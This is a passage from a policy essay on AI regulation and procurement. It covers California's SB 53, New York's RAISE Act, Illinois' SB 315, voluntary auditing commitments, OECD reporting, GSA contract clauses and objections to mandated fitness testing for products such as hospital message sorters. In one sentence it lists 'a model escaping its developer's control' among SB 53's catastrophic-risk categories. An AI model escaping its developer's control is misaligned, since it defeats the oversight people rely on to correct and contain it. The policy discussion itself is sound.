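The rule's future is also doubtful. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. They bind developers until a final rule removes them, so a hospital should check their current status and write the questions it cares about into its contract.

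### Laws about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Model B's 80 missed messages a year fall far outside this definition, even if some of them lead to serious harm.

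Large developers covered by SB 53 must publish a plan for managing these risks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The release report must also state the model's intended uses, its languages and any general restrictions on its use. This gives a buyer a little information about whether the model suits their purpose, but the law doesn't require developers to report a score for any ordinary job.

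New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (listed among the firm's other alerts in Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety plan without finding out how well its model reads patients' messages.

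The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also relies on outside auditors. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Any value to buyers will depend on how independent the auditors are and how much of their work becomes public. But checks on internal controls are unlikely to produce scores for how well a model does a particular job.

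The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions through its voluntary Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework. The OECD says the framework aims for "comparability of risk mitigation measures", and the answers are mostly prose about how a company manages risk. A city could use them to compare two developers' security practices, but not to find out whose model explains housing benefit more accurately.

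SB 53 has one idea worth borrowing, a ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A similar ban covering claims about a model's fitness for a given use would make it riskier for a vendor to hide a bad result by writing "not tested".

### Objections to a mandate

#### Small developers

A required test costs roughly the same whoever pays for it. If a test cost $45,000, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend less than 0.01% of that revenue on it. In a set of state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari analysed, the median contract was worth about $1 million. A small vendor whose only contract was of that size would spend 4.5% of the contract's value on the test, and would have to pay again when its product changed.

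Contractors raised related complaints about GSA's June draft. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased start. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to additional reporting and to terms that depart from normal commercial practice. Both groups represent companies that would bear the compliance costs, but the calculation of those costs for small vendors is hard to dispute.

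Exempting small companies, as the New York law does, makes some sense for catastrophic risk, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. It makes much less sense for fitness, since a small company's message sorter can miss as many emergencies as a large company's. Basing the requirement on the use would be better. Kim and Kesari recommend reviews that become stricter as the risk rises, citing San José and Colorado.

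Buyers could also split the cost of testing. If 50 hospitals needed the same $45,000 test, each would pay $900. Shared tests might even help small vendors. Many buyers prefer established suppliers, but a good result would give them a reason to consider an unknown one. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) similarly suggests that better evaluation could lower operating costs and widen access to trusted AI.

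A mandate also has to say which company in the supply chain does the work. PSC called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Such a developer may never know that a hospital is using its model. The final version of GSA's clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. For fitness reports, the vendor of the finished product should run the main test, because it chooses the instructions, safeguards and alert threshold. The model's developer could supply, once for all its customers, the facts that only it knows, such as whether its training data included the test questions.

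#### Formats frozen too early

A format can become outdated within months. GSA's June draft divided companies into four roles, each with its own companion clause, as Crowell & Moring explains. The final version, about three months later, dropped all four definitions. If GSA had made the draft a formal regulation, contractors would have had to sort themselves into categories the agency no longer wanted.

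A law could avoid this by specifying the facts a report must state and leaving the choice of test open. However good models become, hospitals will need to know the product's version, the number of cases and the number of misses, whereas any given benchmark may soon be too easy. The rules could also expire unless somebody renews them, as the budget office's memo will in December 2027.

That reply solves only part of the problem, because comparable scores also need a common test for each kind of job. A group of hospitals is better able than a legislature to choose that test, and the group can replace it every year. The law would then only need to require vendors to put their models through the test the group chose.

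#### Trade secrets

Developers worry that reports will expose how their products work. Regulators have mostly accepted this concern. The budget office told agencies to avoid requiring vendors to hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under GSA's June draft, contractors needn't disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

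Vendors have a weak case for withholding basic test results. Reporting that a product caught 53 of 60 urgent messages in Spanish may well lose the vendor a sale, but it reveals nothing about the product's design. Vendors have a better case for withholding their instructions to the model, and buyers can usually compare products without them.

Secrecy also matters to the tester. The June draft let the government keep its benchmarks from contractors, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked the government to describe the benchmarks when it signs the contract. Both positions are reasonable. A vendor can't prepare for or challenge a test it knows nothing about, but if it has the questions, it can tune its product to them. Publishing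 the subject, the scoring rule, the pass mark and a few sample questions in advance would partly satisfy both.
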